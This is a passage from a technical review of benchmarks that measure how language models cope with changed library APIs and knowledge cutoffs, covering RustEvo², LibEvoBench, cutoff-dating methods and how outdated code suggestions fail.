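The later tasks could be harder for several reasons. They may include more behavioural changes, for instance, but Liang and colleagues do not break down the two sets by kind of change. A different mix could not explain the whole gap with information. Even if the earlier set had contained only stabilisations and the later one only behavioural changes, the ten-model averages would differ by 27.8 points, slightly less than that gap. A more moderate shift could still account for several points.

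Task generation may also have affected the results. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tasks and tests for Rust versions released after its own cutoff, when there had been little time for examples to appear on GitHub. Some of those tasks may be less natural, or their tests less fair.

The o1-mini results are another hint that difficulty matters. The model's cutoff was October 2023, the month the earlier set ends, while DeepSeek-V3's was nine months later. If the earlier tasks mostly tested knowledge of those Rust releases, o1-mini should have been at a disadvantage, but it scored highest on them. This is weak evidence, since o1-mini is a reasoning model and might have done well on any set of coding problems.

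The benchmark contains tasks that could help settle the question. The two sets leave out 164 of the 588 tasks, most of which presumably come from Rust 1.74 to 1.80, released between November 2023 and July 2024. Many of the changes in those versions would have come after o1-mini's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3's. Comparing the two models on these tasks, and on the earlier and later sets, would vary the cutoff while keeping the tasks the same. Liang and colleagues do not publish this comparison.

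One comparison tested ten models on 50 generated tasks about functions in Rust's standard libraries that had been stable since before version 1.70, with no breaking changes since, and on 50 comparable tasks about changed APIs from RustEvo². The models averaged 72.2% on the stable functions and 54.6% on the changed ones, and each model did better on the stable set.

With only 50 tasks per set, the 17.6-point difference has an interval of roughly −1 to 36 for one model at these rates. The comparison also provides little evidence about cutoffs, because all the prompts included API information and the stable functions are older, so models had years of examples to learn from. It does suggest that tasks about changed functions are harder even for a model that has the relevant facts.

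### The retrieval experiment

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a search program could make up for missing knowledge. It searched their collection of API changes, and GPT-4o-mini summarised the results for the model writing the code. On changes released after the cutoff, five models averaged 34.9% without retrieval and 48.4% with it.

They report 57.7% for the same models when the correct API information was supplied directly, and conclude that retrieval closes about 60% of the gap. That conclusion doesn't hold up. The five scores behind the 57.7% are identical to the models' scores on the whole benchmark, which includes the easier, earlier tasks. Three of the models also took part in the cutoff test, where their scores on later changes with information were much lower:

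| Model | No information | Retrieval | Information supplied, as given in the retrieval experiment | Information supplied, in the cutoff test |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| o1-mini | 35.6% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.0% | 46.5% | 54.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.7% | 42.9% | 55.3% | 42.7% |

For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, retrieval did as well as supplying the right information had done in the cutoff test, and for o1-mini it did better. The baselines for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are almost the same in the two experiments, so the tasks were probably almost the same too. The o1-mini baseline is five points higher in the retrieval experiment, which may be random variation, because the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary.

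Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best with and without retrieval, which Liang and colleagues partly attribute to its possibly more recent training cutoff. If a later cutoff did help, some of the tasks were not new to the model.

The 13.5-point gain is a believable measure of how much retrieval helped these models on these tasks. It does not measure how much retrieval corrected outdated knowledge, because supplying information in the cutoff test raised scores by 14.8 points even on changes released before the cutoff, which the models should already have known.

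### What a control group would show

A better design would add a control group of tasks that match the test tasks in everything except the change being studied. For each group of releases, researchers would use the same method to write tasks about functions that had just changed and tasks about functions that had stayed the same. A model trained before a release would still have correct information about the unchanged functions. If its score on those functions is lower for later releases than for earlier ones, outdated knowledge can't be the reason.

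The invented scores below give the changed functions nearly the same fall as in RustEvo², with two possible results for the control group:

| Tasks | Earlier releases | Later releases | Fall |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Changed functions | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| Unchanged functions, possibility A | 72% | 71% | 1 point |
| Unchanged functions, possibility B | 72% | 52% | 20 points |

In possibility A, the later tasks are about as hard as the earlier ones, and the cutoff effect is 24 − 1 = 23 points. In possibility B, the later tasks are much harder whether or not a function changed, and the effect is only 4 points. Without the control group, the two cases would look the same.

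The subtraction makes the result less precise because all four scores are uncertain. With 200 tasks in each of the four cells, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. That would be small enough to detect the effect in possibility A, but in possibility B it would leave open whether there was any effect.

As a control, Cipollone and colleagues included stable APIs from the same releases in LibEvoBench. Scores on these stayed flat, while scores on evolving APIs fell, and fell further after the training cutoff.

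In an older study, *On the Generalizability of Deep Learning-based Code Completion Across Programming Language Versions*, Ciniselli, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2024) made a similar comparison within single releases. They trained a model on Java 8 code and asked it to complete code in other Java versions. For Java 11, 14 and 17, they compared test items that used newly introduced APIs with items from the same version that did not. The model did better on the items without new APIs in at least three-quarters of the comparisons. They also concluded that new APIs could not be the only reason for the drop in accuracy on other Java versions. They scored by exact match and used a model that is small by current standards, but the result supports both explanations of the RustEvo² gap.

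### Other before-and-after tests

Most other before-and-after tests from 2025 and 2026 cover bug fixing or research tasks, where a model may have been trained on the solution itself. These tests don't measure knowledge of an API, but they show how task difficulty can distort before-and-after comparisons.

The most careful test is Live-kBench, from *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). Agents had to write a patch for each of 534 Linux crashes found by an automated testing program. Huang and colleagues split the crashes at January 31, 2025, because Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have a published cutoff of January 2025. They scored each patch by whether it stopped the crash and whether another model judged it equivalent to the developers' own patch.

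| Model and measure | Fixed before cutoff | Fixed after cutoff | Gap |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, crash stopped | 77.8% | 72.9% | 5.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, same as developers' patch | 16.7% | 13.6% | 3.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, crash stopped | 67.9% | 61.8% | 6.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, same as developers' patch | 13.3% | 11.3% | 2.0 points |

The figures are averages over ten attempts for Gemini and three for Claude. Huang and colleagues report that results were up to 25% better on older bugs. This is a relative difference, based on Gemini matching the developers' patch at least once in ten attempts for 33.0% of bugs from before the cutoff and 26.3% of those from after it. The gap of 6.8 percentage points has an interval of about −1 to 15, so chance could account for it.

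Huang and colleagues also checked whether the two groups of bugs were comparable. The developers' patches were similar in size, and 42% of those for the earlier bugs and 47% of those for the later bugs were five lines or fewer. Most of the earlier bugs were in parts of Linux that also appeared in the later group. These similarities don't prove that the two groups were equally difficult, but Liang and colleagues did less to compare their two sets.

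*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) tested agents on bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of tools for turning source code into programs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well on bugs that developers fixed after the models' release as on earlier ones, possibly because the newer group contained few medium and hard cases. Automatic scoring was also unreliable, since experts judged every passing patch from one of the two agent programs to be invalid.

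*FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover the findings of published research, and it controls for difficulty by comparing older and newer tasks separately at easy, medium and hard levels. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before its cutoff and 42.1 on those from after it, but on hard tasks it scored 12.2 before and 20.1 after. With GPT-5, the easy scores were almost equal, at 61.8 and 61.6. Scores were not consistently higher on older tasks, but the 40 tasks were split into six groups, leaving very few in each.

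*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) also found no clear trend by date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved a roughly stable share of GitHub issues created between early 2024 and early 2025. Fixing an issue mostly requires understanding the project's own code, which the agent can read, so outdated knowledge of a library would matter less than it does in RustEvo².

Some studies test only library changes released after the training cutoff. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) used API updates from after the cutoffs of the models it tested, and Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, included Rust tasks based on recently updated libraries. This is a sensible way to compare methods for helping a model, but it can't measure how much accuracy the model lost, because there is no score on earlier changes for comparison.

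### Where a model's knowledge ends

All of these tests depend on a cutoff date, and published dates are only approximate. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff each model's developer published, the cutoff in the model's own answer when asked, and a cutoff measured by testing. For DeepSeek-V3, the developer published no date, the model's answer was September 2023, and the measured cutoff was July 2024. Liang and colleagues also used July 2024, so their cutoff for that model looks right. For Claude Sonnet 4, which has a published cutoff of January 2025, the benchmark detected boundaries in February 2023 and December 2024, which suggests that a model's knowledge may decline in stages.

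*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined which library versions ten models specified in their code. Depending on the model, the median version was 9 to 31 months older than the training cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B had the longest lag and the most recent cutoff of the ten. Models likely choose older versions because a version released years before the cutoff appears in far more documentation and dependency files than one released shortly before it.

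A task about a change made just before the cutoff can be nearly as unfamiliar to the model as one about a change made just after. Before-and-after tests that put such tasks in the "before" group will understate the loss in accuracy. Leaving out the year or so on either side of the cutoff would give a cleaner comparison, but the two sets of tasks would then differ more in other ways.

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) decide what is new to a model by testing it. They collected Python APIs introduced or changed after December 2023 and generated tasks for them. For each model, they kept only the tasks it failed in all three attempts without documentation. To remove impossible tasks, they also required a strong model to solve each one when given the documentation. This left 1,670 tasks on 856 APIs for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, their main test model.

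Keeping only the tasks a model has failed catches gaps in its knowledge on either side of the official cutoff, and researchers can repeat this filter for each new model. But the filter can also keep tasks that the model failed because they were difficult, including some about functions it knew. Because the model has already failed every remaining task, researchers can use the benchmark to find which kinds of help work, but not to measure how much accuracy the model lost as time passed.

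## Accuracy across versions a model has already seen

Models also make mistakes about library versions that came out well before their training cutoff. Cipollone and colleagues measured this with LibEvoBench, released in June 2026, which covers 29 versions of three Python libraries. The three strongest models tested scored 5.6 to 6.9 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on those that had not. All three had cutoffs later than every version tested, so their training data could have included the right answers.

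### A record of what each version contained

Cipollone and colleagues collected about 70,000 dependency files from public GitHub projects and counted which libraries and versions they pinned. Many projects were several years behind the newest release. The researchers chose PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy (a collection of scientific routines) and took the ten most often pinned versions of each. Their software could not process SciPy 1.5, which left nine versions of that library.

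They then built a table with a row for each of about 11,400 public APIs and a column for each version. For each cell, they checked the index that the library's developers publish with the documentation and the contents of the installed package. An API counts as present in a version only if it appears in both. If it appears in just one, the cell is usually marked unclear, which happened in 3.4% of cases. For example, `torch.Size` would be unclear in every version whose documentation omitted it. But an API that permanently disappears from the documentation counts as removed, even if calls to it still work.

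A second table records signatures in the same way. Together, the tables divide the APIs into stable ones, whose signatures are the same in every version covered, and evolving ones, which the developers added, removed or altered at some point. Between 33% and 71% of APIs are evolving, depending on the library. Neither table records what a function returns, so a function counts as stable if only its behaviour changed.

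### Three tasks and four prompt levels

The first task is to fill a gap in real code. Cipollone and colleagues took the code from GitHub projects that pin one of the 29 versions, and removed a single call to the library. One item comes from a project that uses PyTorch 2.2:

```python
if cfg.compile:
    print("Compiling model ...")
    model = torch.____
```

The missing function is `torch.compile`, which PyTorch added in version 2.0. Each item comes in four forms:

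| Level | Contents of the prompt | What the score measures |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| L0 | The code around the gap | Whether the model names the right function |
| L1 | The code and a description of the function, with its name removed | Whether the model names the right function |
| L2 | The same as L1, plus the library version | Whether the model names the right function |
| L3 | The code, the version and the function's name | The share of the correct parameters that the model supplies |

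In the second task, API identification, the model sees a description and part of a function's path and has to complete the path. For example, given a description of the inverse fast Hankel transform in `scipy.fft`, it should answer `ifht`. In the third task, signature recall, the model sees the function's full name and a version and has to give the signature.

The signature recall score is an F1 calculated on parameters instead of API calls. The scoring program extracts only the parameter names, not their order or defaults, so a model would lose no points for giving an outdated default, such as the old value of `sort` in pandas' `append`.

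The test has about 124,000 items, covering every evolving API for which the researchers had usable material and, for comparison, a fixed sample of up to 1,000 stable APIs per library. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba answered each item once, without using tools or reasoning step by step first. The test has no results for the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models.

### The combined score

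Cipollone and colleagues summarise each model's results in a Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS). For each library, task and version $v$, they take the score on stable APIs, $S_v$, and the score on evolving APIs, $E_v$, and combine them in a harmonic mean:

$$B_v = \frac{2 S_v E_v}{S_v + E_v}$$

A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average is. With scores of 100 and 50 it gives 67 rather than 75, so a model can't make up for poor knowledge of evolving APIs by doing well on stable ones. SEUS then subtracts two penalties and averages over the $N$ combinations of library $\ell$ and task $t$:

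$$\text{SEUS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(\ell, t)} \Big( \text{mean}_v(B_v) - 0.5 \cdot \text{Std}_v(E_v) - 0.5 \cdot A_{\ell,t} \Big)$$

The first penalty is half the standard deviation of the evolving scores across versions, and it lowers the score of a model that does much better on some versions than others. The second is half of $A_{\ell,t}$, the rate of anachronistic errors, answers that would be right for a different version of the library.

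GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on stable APIs and 86.4 on evolving ones, with penalties of 2.0 and 1.0 after halving:

$$\frac{2 \times 92.0 \times 86.4}{92.0 + 86.4} \approx 89.1 \qquad\qquad 89.1 - 2.0 - 1.0 = 86.1$$

The published score is 86.0. It differs slightly because the published figures are rounded and because the researchers calculate $B_v$ separately for each library, task and version before averaging, which can't give a higher result than combining the overall averages.

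| Model | Stable | Evolving | Gap | Stability penalty | Anachronism penalty | SEUS |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 77.3 |
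| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6 | 69.8 | 11.8 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 67.5 | 12.2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 52.6 |

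The choice of 0.5 for the penalties hardly affects the order. Across the 25 combinations of weights the researchers tried, the rank correlation with the published order never fell below 0.995. But SEUS mostly reflects how well a model knows the libraries in general. Qwen3.5 35B, for example, comes last but loses fewer points on evolving APIs than GPT-5.1. The gap column better measures the effect of library changes. Among the OpenAI models, the gap has roughly halved, from about 12 points for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to about 6 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

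### Newer versions, lower scores

Accuracy on stable APIs was almost the same for every version. On evolving APIs, it was nearly as high in the oldest versions, but fell steadily towards the newest. It fell at almost the same rate for all three Qwen3.5 models, although the largest has about eleven times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the smallest.

The researchers also tested whether reasoning first helps models on PyTorch, the library with the largest gap. They tested only three models because a full run takes about 172,000 requests per model and reasoning costs roughly ten times as much. The table gives the gap between stable and evolving APIs in percentage points.

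| Model | Oldest version | Newest version | Oldest version, with reasoning | Newest version, with reasoning |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 | 24.8 | 5.2 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 10.9 |

Reasoning raised scores on both kinds of API and narrowed the gap between them by one to three points, but the gap still grew about as much from the oldest to the newest versions as it did without reasoning. This is plausible because reasoning is little help when a model has never learned a parameter's name.

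The loss also depends heavily on the task. These are GPT-5.5's scores on stable and evolving APIs, in percent:

| Task | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Filling a gap in code (L1) | 90.4 and 89.0 | 88.0 and 83.6 | 95.4 and 90.1 |
| API identification | 92.3 and 84.3 | 92.2 and 87.2 | 89.3 and 87.7 |
| Signature recall | 95.7 and 86.1 | 92.5 and 88.4 | 99.0 and 80.1 |

The first row is the closest to ordinary programming, and its losses are one to five points. The PyTorch difference of 1.4 points is within the margin of error. Losses are much larger for signature recall, up to 19 points in SciPy, because the model has to list every parameter, whereas most real calls use only a few. A programmer who uses one of the strongest models for code completion would therefore probably notice less of a problem than the overall gap suggests.

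GitChameleon 2.0 mostly found no significant effect of release year, but with only 328 problems it could easily miss a gradual decline. LibEvoBench's result also held when the researchers repeated the identification and signature tasks on three more libraries (Django, Transformers and aiohttp) with GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### Describing the function and naming the version

Adding a description of the missing function to the code (the step from L0 to L1) raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The description explains what the missing code should do, which is often unclear from the surrounding code, but it omits the function's name and signature, so it can't correct an outdated parameter. The gain therefore doesn't measure how much full, current documentation would help.

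Naming the library version (the step from L1 to L2) barely changed accuracy. On evolving PyTorch APIs, accuracy rose 1.2 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell 0.1 for Sonnet 4.6. With reasoning, the gains were 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points, respectively. VersiCode and LibEvolutionEval found similarly small effects in 2024 models.

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models are "version-oblivious", but the evidence is weaker than it looks because L1 and L2 score only the function's name, which usually stays the same for as long as the function exists. Even on evolving APIs, about 1% of answers or fewer named a function from the wrong version in most cases, so there were few mistakes that giving the version number could correct. The version should matter more for parameters, but every prompt in the parameter tasks includes it, and the researchers did not test those tasks without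 it.

### Wrong versions and invented names

Because the two tables cover every version, a program can sort the wrong answers by type. A wrong function name may belong to a different function in the required version, exist only in other versions (an anachronistic error), or not exist in any version. A wrong parameter can only be one of the last two types. For example, PyTorch added a `weights_only` parameter to `torch.load` in version 1.13, so using it in code for version 1.12 is an anachronistic error.

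The table shows the results for evolving PyTorch APIs, in percent. The signature rows are shares of the parameters that the model wrote.

| Task | Model | Correct | Another function from the right version | From a different version only | In no version |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Filling a gap in code (L2) | GPT-5.1 | 67.8 | 15.1 | 0.5 | 15.9 |
| Filling a gap in code (L2) | GPT-5.5 | 90.4 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
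| API identification | GPT-5.1 | 54.8 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 34.2 |
| API identification | GPT-5.5 | 84.3 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Signature recall | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | not applicable | 12.2 | 26.3 |
| Signature recall | GPT-5.5 | 87.1 | not applicable | 6.3 | 6.5 |

According to Cipollone and colleagues, models mostly confuse real functions with each other and seldom invent new ones. This holds for GPT-5.5 here and for most models on NumPy, but GPT-5.1 invented PyTorch names more than three times as often as it confused real ones in the identification task.

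Anachronistic errors are common in signatures but rare in function names. Across models and libraries, they made up roughly 4% to 14% of the parameters in the signature task, and they were more frequent in newer versions. In real code at L3, they made up about 1% to 3%. The researchers think that models writing code tend to include only the parameters they are most confident about, so the weakness shows up as missing parameters.

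The "in no version" category probably includes some correct answers, because some Python functions accept named inputs that don't appear in their signature, and the program counts these as invented.

### Limits of the test

LibEvoBench doesn't run the code, so it marks an answer wrong if it gets the same result with a different function. Some errors in the code task are therefore probably acceptable solutions. This should affect stable and evolving APIs equally, unless changed functions more often have an older equivalent that still works. In Rust they often do, as the `first_chunk_mut` example showed, so the gap between stable and evolving APIs would overstate how often code fails.

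The code comes from public GitHub projects, which may also have been in the models' training data. Cipollone and colleagues could not check this directly, but they give some reasons to think it had little effect. For instance, the decline also appears in the two tasks that don't use GitHub code. The flat scores on stable APIs also make a large effect less likely, because a model that had memorised projects would probably do better on old projects, which have had longer to spread, whether or not the missing function had changed.

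In NumPy, several models did better on evolving APIs than on stable ones in the code task. At L1, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.3% on evolving APIs and 65.9% on stable ones, and Qwen3.5 35B scored 56.0% and 47.6%. The margins of error do not overlap for either model. These results contradict the researchers' claim that models consistently do worse on evolving APIs across all libraries and tasks. One possible reason is that the changed NumPy functions in the sample are relatively well known, but there is no breakdown to confirm this.

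The models also had a single attempt and no tools, whereas a coding agent can read files and run tests. In a further experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool, with reasoning switched on, for all 16,444 PyTorch code tasks at L2, and it never searched. They argue that a model searches only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and an outdated call looks familiar. The instructions may also have discouraged searching, since they asked for only the missing code.

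### Is the cutoff the cause?

The newest library versions are also the closest to a model's training cutoff, or past it. To separate a version's newness from its timing relative to the cutoff, Cipollone and colleagues grouped versions into ten-month periods by how long before or after each model's published cutoff they were released. They left out the Qwen models because Alibaba does not publish their cutoffs.

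All 29 versions predate the training cutoffs of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (December 2025). These models still did worse on evolving APIs than on stable ones, even in the oldest versions, and the gap widened towards the newest. For models with a cutoff partway through the range, accuracy on evolving APIs fell by 4.8 points over the periods before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Accuracy on stable APIs did not decline.

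The cutoff clearly isn't the only cause of the decline, because otherwise a model should do equally well on all the versions it could have trained on. The further drop of 8.3 points suggests that the cutoff still matters. The researchers do not give the number of periods on each side of the cutoff, which is needed to compare how steep the two declines are.

They also argue that if closeness to the cutoff were responsible, scores on stable APIs would fall as well. But a stable function has the same signature in every version, so a model can learn it from code for the oldest version and get it right for the newest. The flat scores on stable APIs do show that items from newer versions are not harder in general, which is the control that RustEvo² lacked.

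### The amount of code for each version

Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code existed for each version when the developers trained the model. If PyTorch changed a function three months before the cutoff, most of the training examples still show the old form, so the model is likely to reproduce it.

Several results fit this explanation. The decline is gradual and begins long before the cutoff. It is about the same in small and large Qwen models, which share their training data. The gap is also narrower in models with later cutoffs, which would have seen more code for any given version, but those models are better in other respects too.

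But the researchers did not count the code. They could have made a rough check, since they had collected about 1.76 million uses of the three libraries from projects with known versions. Comparing how often each function was used in each version with the models' scores would have tested the explanation more directly, even though GitHub projects are only part of what models train on.

A count would also help because the two groups contain different functions. Every stable API already existed in the oldest version covered, while the evolving APIs in the newest versions include recent additions, some of them for specialised jobs that few people do. A later cutoff would fix a shortage of examples caused by recency, but these specialised functions might remain difficult for models years from now because hardly anyone writes code with them.

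### Counting old text in the training data

The best direct evidence that the amount of text matters comes from Wikipedia. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff", defined separately for each source, such as Wikipedia or a body of law, as the date of the version that best matches what the model has learned.

Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came $i$-th in a text of $N$ tokens, then

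$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and familiar text has lower perplexity. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured the average perplexity for each month. They defined the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

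RedPajama's developers included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its openly available training data, but the model's effective cutoff was the middle of 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Most of it came through Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, where even recent editions contain many old copies. The developers' deduplication software missed these copies because they differed slightly from one another.

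A comparison between two versions of Pythia, another open model, comes close to an experiment. The first was trained on data that included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and its effective cutoff was exactly March 2020. The developers removed duplicates, including the extra Wikipedia copies, from the second version's training data, and its effective cutoff was earlier. With fewer copies of the newer text, the older text had more influence on the model.

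The finding shows the mechanism at work where researchers could count the text, but it doesn't prove the explanation for LibEvoBench, because these models were fairly small and Wikipedia pages are not code. Library documentation and tutorials also exist in many slightly different copies across the web, and nothing removes the old ones when a new version comes out.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the method on five newer open models from the OLMo2 and Llama 3 families. All five had training data up to December 2023, but the best-matching Wikipedia dates were 37 to 63 months earlier. At least eight months of each gap is unavoidable because the Wikipedia collection ends in April 2023.

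They also gave the models phrases such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the likely next word was in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied current year. Across 13 models, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for estimates based on perplexity. The implied year moved later when OLMo2's developers began a second training stage with newer text.

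The verb test gives a better estimate of when training data ends. But the Wikipedia dates are probably more relevant to code suggestions, because a model can be trained on some text from late 2023 and still mostly reproduce information from 2019.

### Measured dates for newer models

Cheng's method requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Researchers testing commercial models instead ask questions about dated events and look for the date after which the answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* uses 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, scored from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4, which is also in LibEvoBench, averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then to December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. *LLMLagBench* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model in stages. But models from eight other developers, including Google, Meta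 and OpenAI, also get worse in the same two weeks of February 2023. A change in the questions, or in the text available on the web, seems a more likely cause of that first drop than nine companies having the same training schedule.

The most recent results are from finance. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, on topics such as interest rates and share prices. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that falls from a high level to a low one, and defined the boundary as the first month at the low level. The range in the last column shows how much the boundary moved when they resampled the questions.

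| Model | Cutoff published by the developer | Measured boundary | Range |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

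The developers' cutoff dates hold up quite well here, although GPT-5.6 Sol seems to know about events after its published date. Older models that could not have known the answers scored close to 25%, the rate for guessing, so the later questions were not simply harder. But the boundary marks the end of the decline in accuracy, which for Claude Haiku 5.5 started in October 2025, eight months earlier. That gradual loss resembles the one in LibEvoBench, although financial news and new function signatures may not spread through the web at the same speed.

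The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 is Anthropic's cutoff for reliable knowledge, but the model's training data runs five months later, to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data also runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic, but the before-and-after comparison of Linux bugs used the model's reliable knowledge cutoff, January 2025. Some of the bugs the comparison treated as new could therefore have been in the training data.

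A model can also know about a change and still give the old answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units. When asked about units absorbed in the reform, 12 of the models gave only the old answer 89% to 100% of the time. The other four, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 6% to 70% of cases, and in 0% to 38% when the prompt included a date after the reform. The researchers warn that a plain question can make a model look ignorant when it is only defaulting to the older fact. They suspect that the large amount of older text causes this, but like Cipollone and colleagues, they did not measure the training data.

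## How outdated suggestions fail, and which checks catch them

Outdated suggestions fail in different ways, which a benchmark's right-or-wrong scoring doesn't show. A call to a removed function stops the program at once, but a changed rounding rule can put slightly wrong totals into a database for months before anyone notices. The table orders the main kinds of failure from most to least visible.

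| Failure | Example | Compiler or type checker | When the code runs | Tests |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Missing function or parameter | `sales.append(extra)` on pandas 2.0 | Often reports it | Stops with an error | Fail if they reach the line |
| Deprecated call that still works | `np.alltrue(x)` on NumPy 1.25 | Reports it in some languages | Prints a warning, which Python may hide | Pass |
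| Working but old idiom | A hand-written loop for a job that now has its own function | No report | No sign | Pass |
| Silent failure | `np.float32(16777216) + 1.0` on NumPy 2.0 | No report | Usually no sign | Fail only with the right input |

### Missing functions and parameters

An outdated import is the easiest failure to find, because Python programs usually import their libraries in the first few lines and stop there if something is missing. An outdated call causes an error only when the program reaches it. This function contains the pandas call that version 2.0 removed:

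```python
def export(table, extra=None):
    if extra is not None:
        table = table.append(extra)
    return table.to_csv()
```

Under pandas 2.0 it works every time until somebody passes `extra`, and a test that never does so will pass.

In languages such as Rust and Go, a compiler translates the whole program before it runs and rejects calls to functions that the installed library lacks. Python doesn't make this check, but programmers can add a type checker, which reads the code without running it and compares each call with the library's functions and parameters. Type checkers work well for many libraries but have gaps. For example, pandas lets people write `table.units` to get the column named "units", so a checker may treat the removed method `table.append` as a column name and accept it.

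*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, the 2026 study of which library versions models specify, also compared a type checker with tests. GPT-5.4 wrote programs for 724 tasks and named a version for most of the libraries it used. The researchers installed those versions, ran the type checker ty, and then ran the tests. They counted a failed installation as a problem.

| Result before running | Passed the tests | Failed the tests |
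| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| No problem found | 293 | 267 |
| Problem found | 59 | 105 |

Programs in which the static check reported no problem passed the tests 52% of the time, compared with 36% for programs with a reported problem. The researchers call the check a strong predictor of success, but this difference is modest. The check caught 105 of the 372 failing programs. It couldn't be expected to catch all the others, since 57% of the failing programs ran and returned a result that the tests rejected, and many of those failures probably came from ordinary programming mistakes unrelated to library versions.

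### Deprecated calls that still work

A deprecated call still returns the right result, so the tests pass and the only sign is a warning. By default, Python shows a `DeprecationWarning` only for calls in the script the user ran, and hides it for calls inside imported modules, where most of a larger project's code is. pandas avoided this problem with `append` by using `FutureWarning`, which Python shows everywhere. Test tools such as pytest list the hidden warnings after a run, and a project can set Python to treat them as errors.

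*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of how often models suggest deprecated calls. It used 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements, drawn from the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries. One pair involves PyTorch's least-squares function, which fits a line or surface to data and has been renamed twice, from `torch.gels` to `torch.lstsq` in August 2019 and then to `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021.

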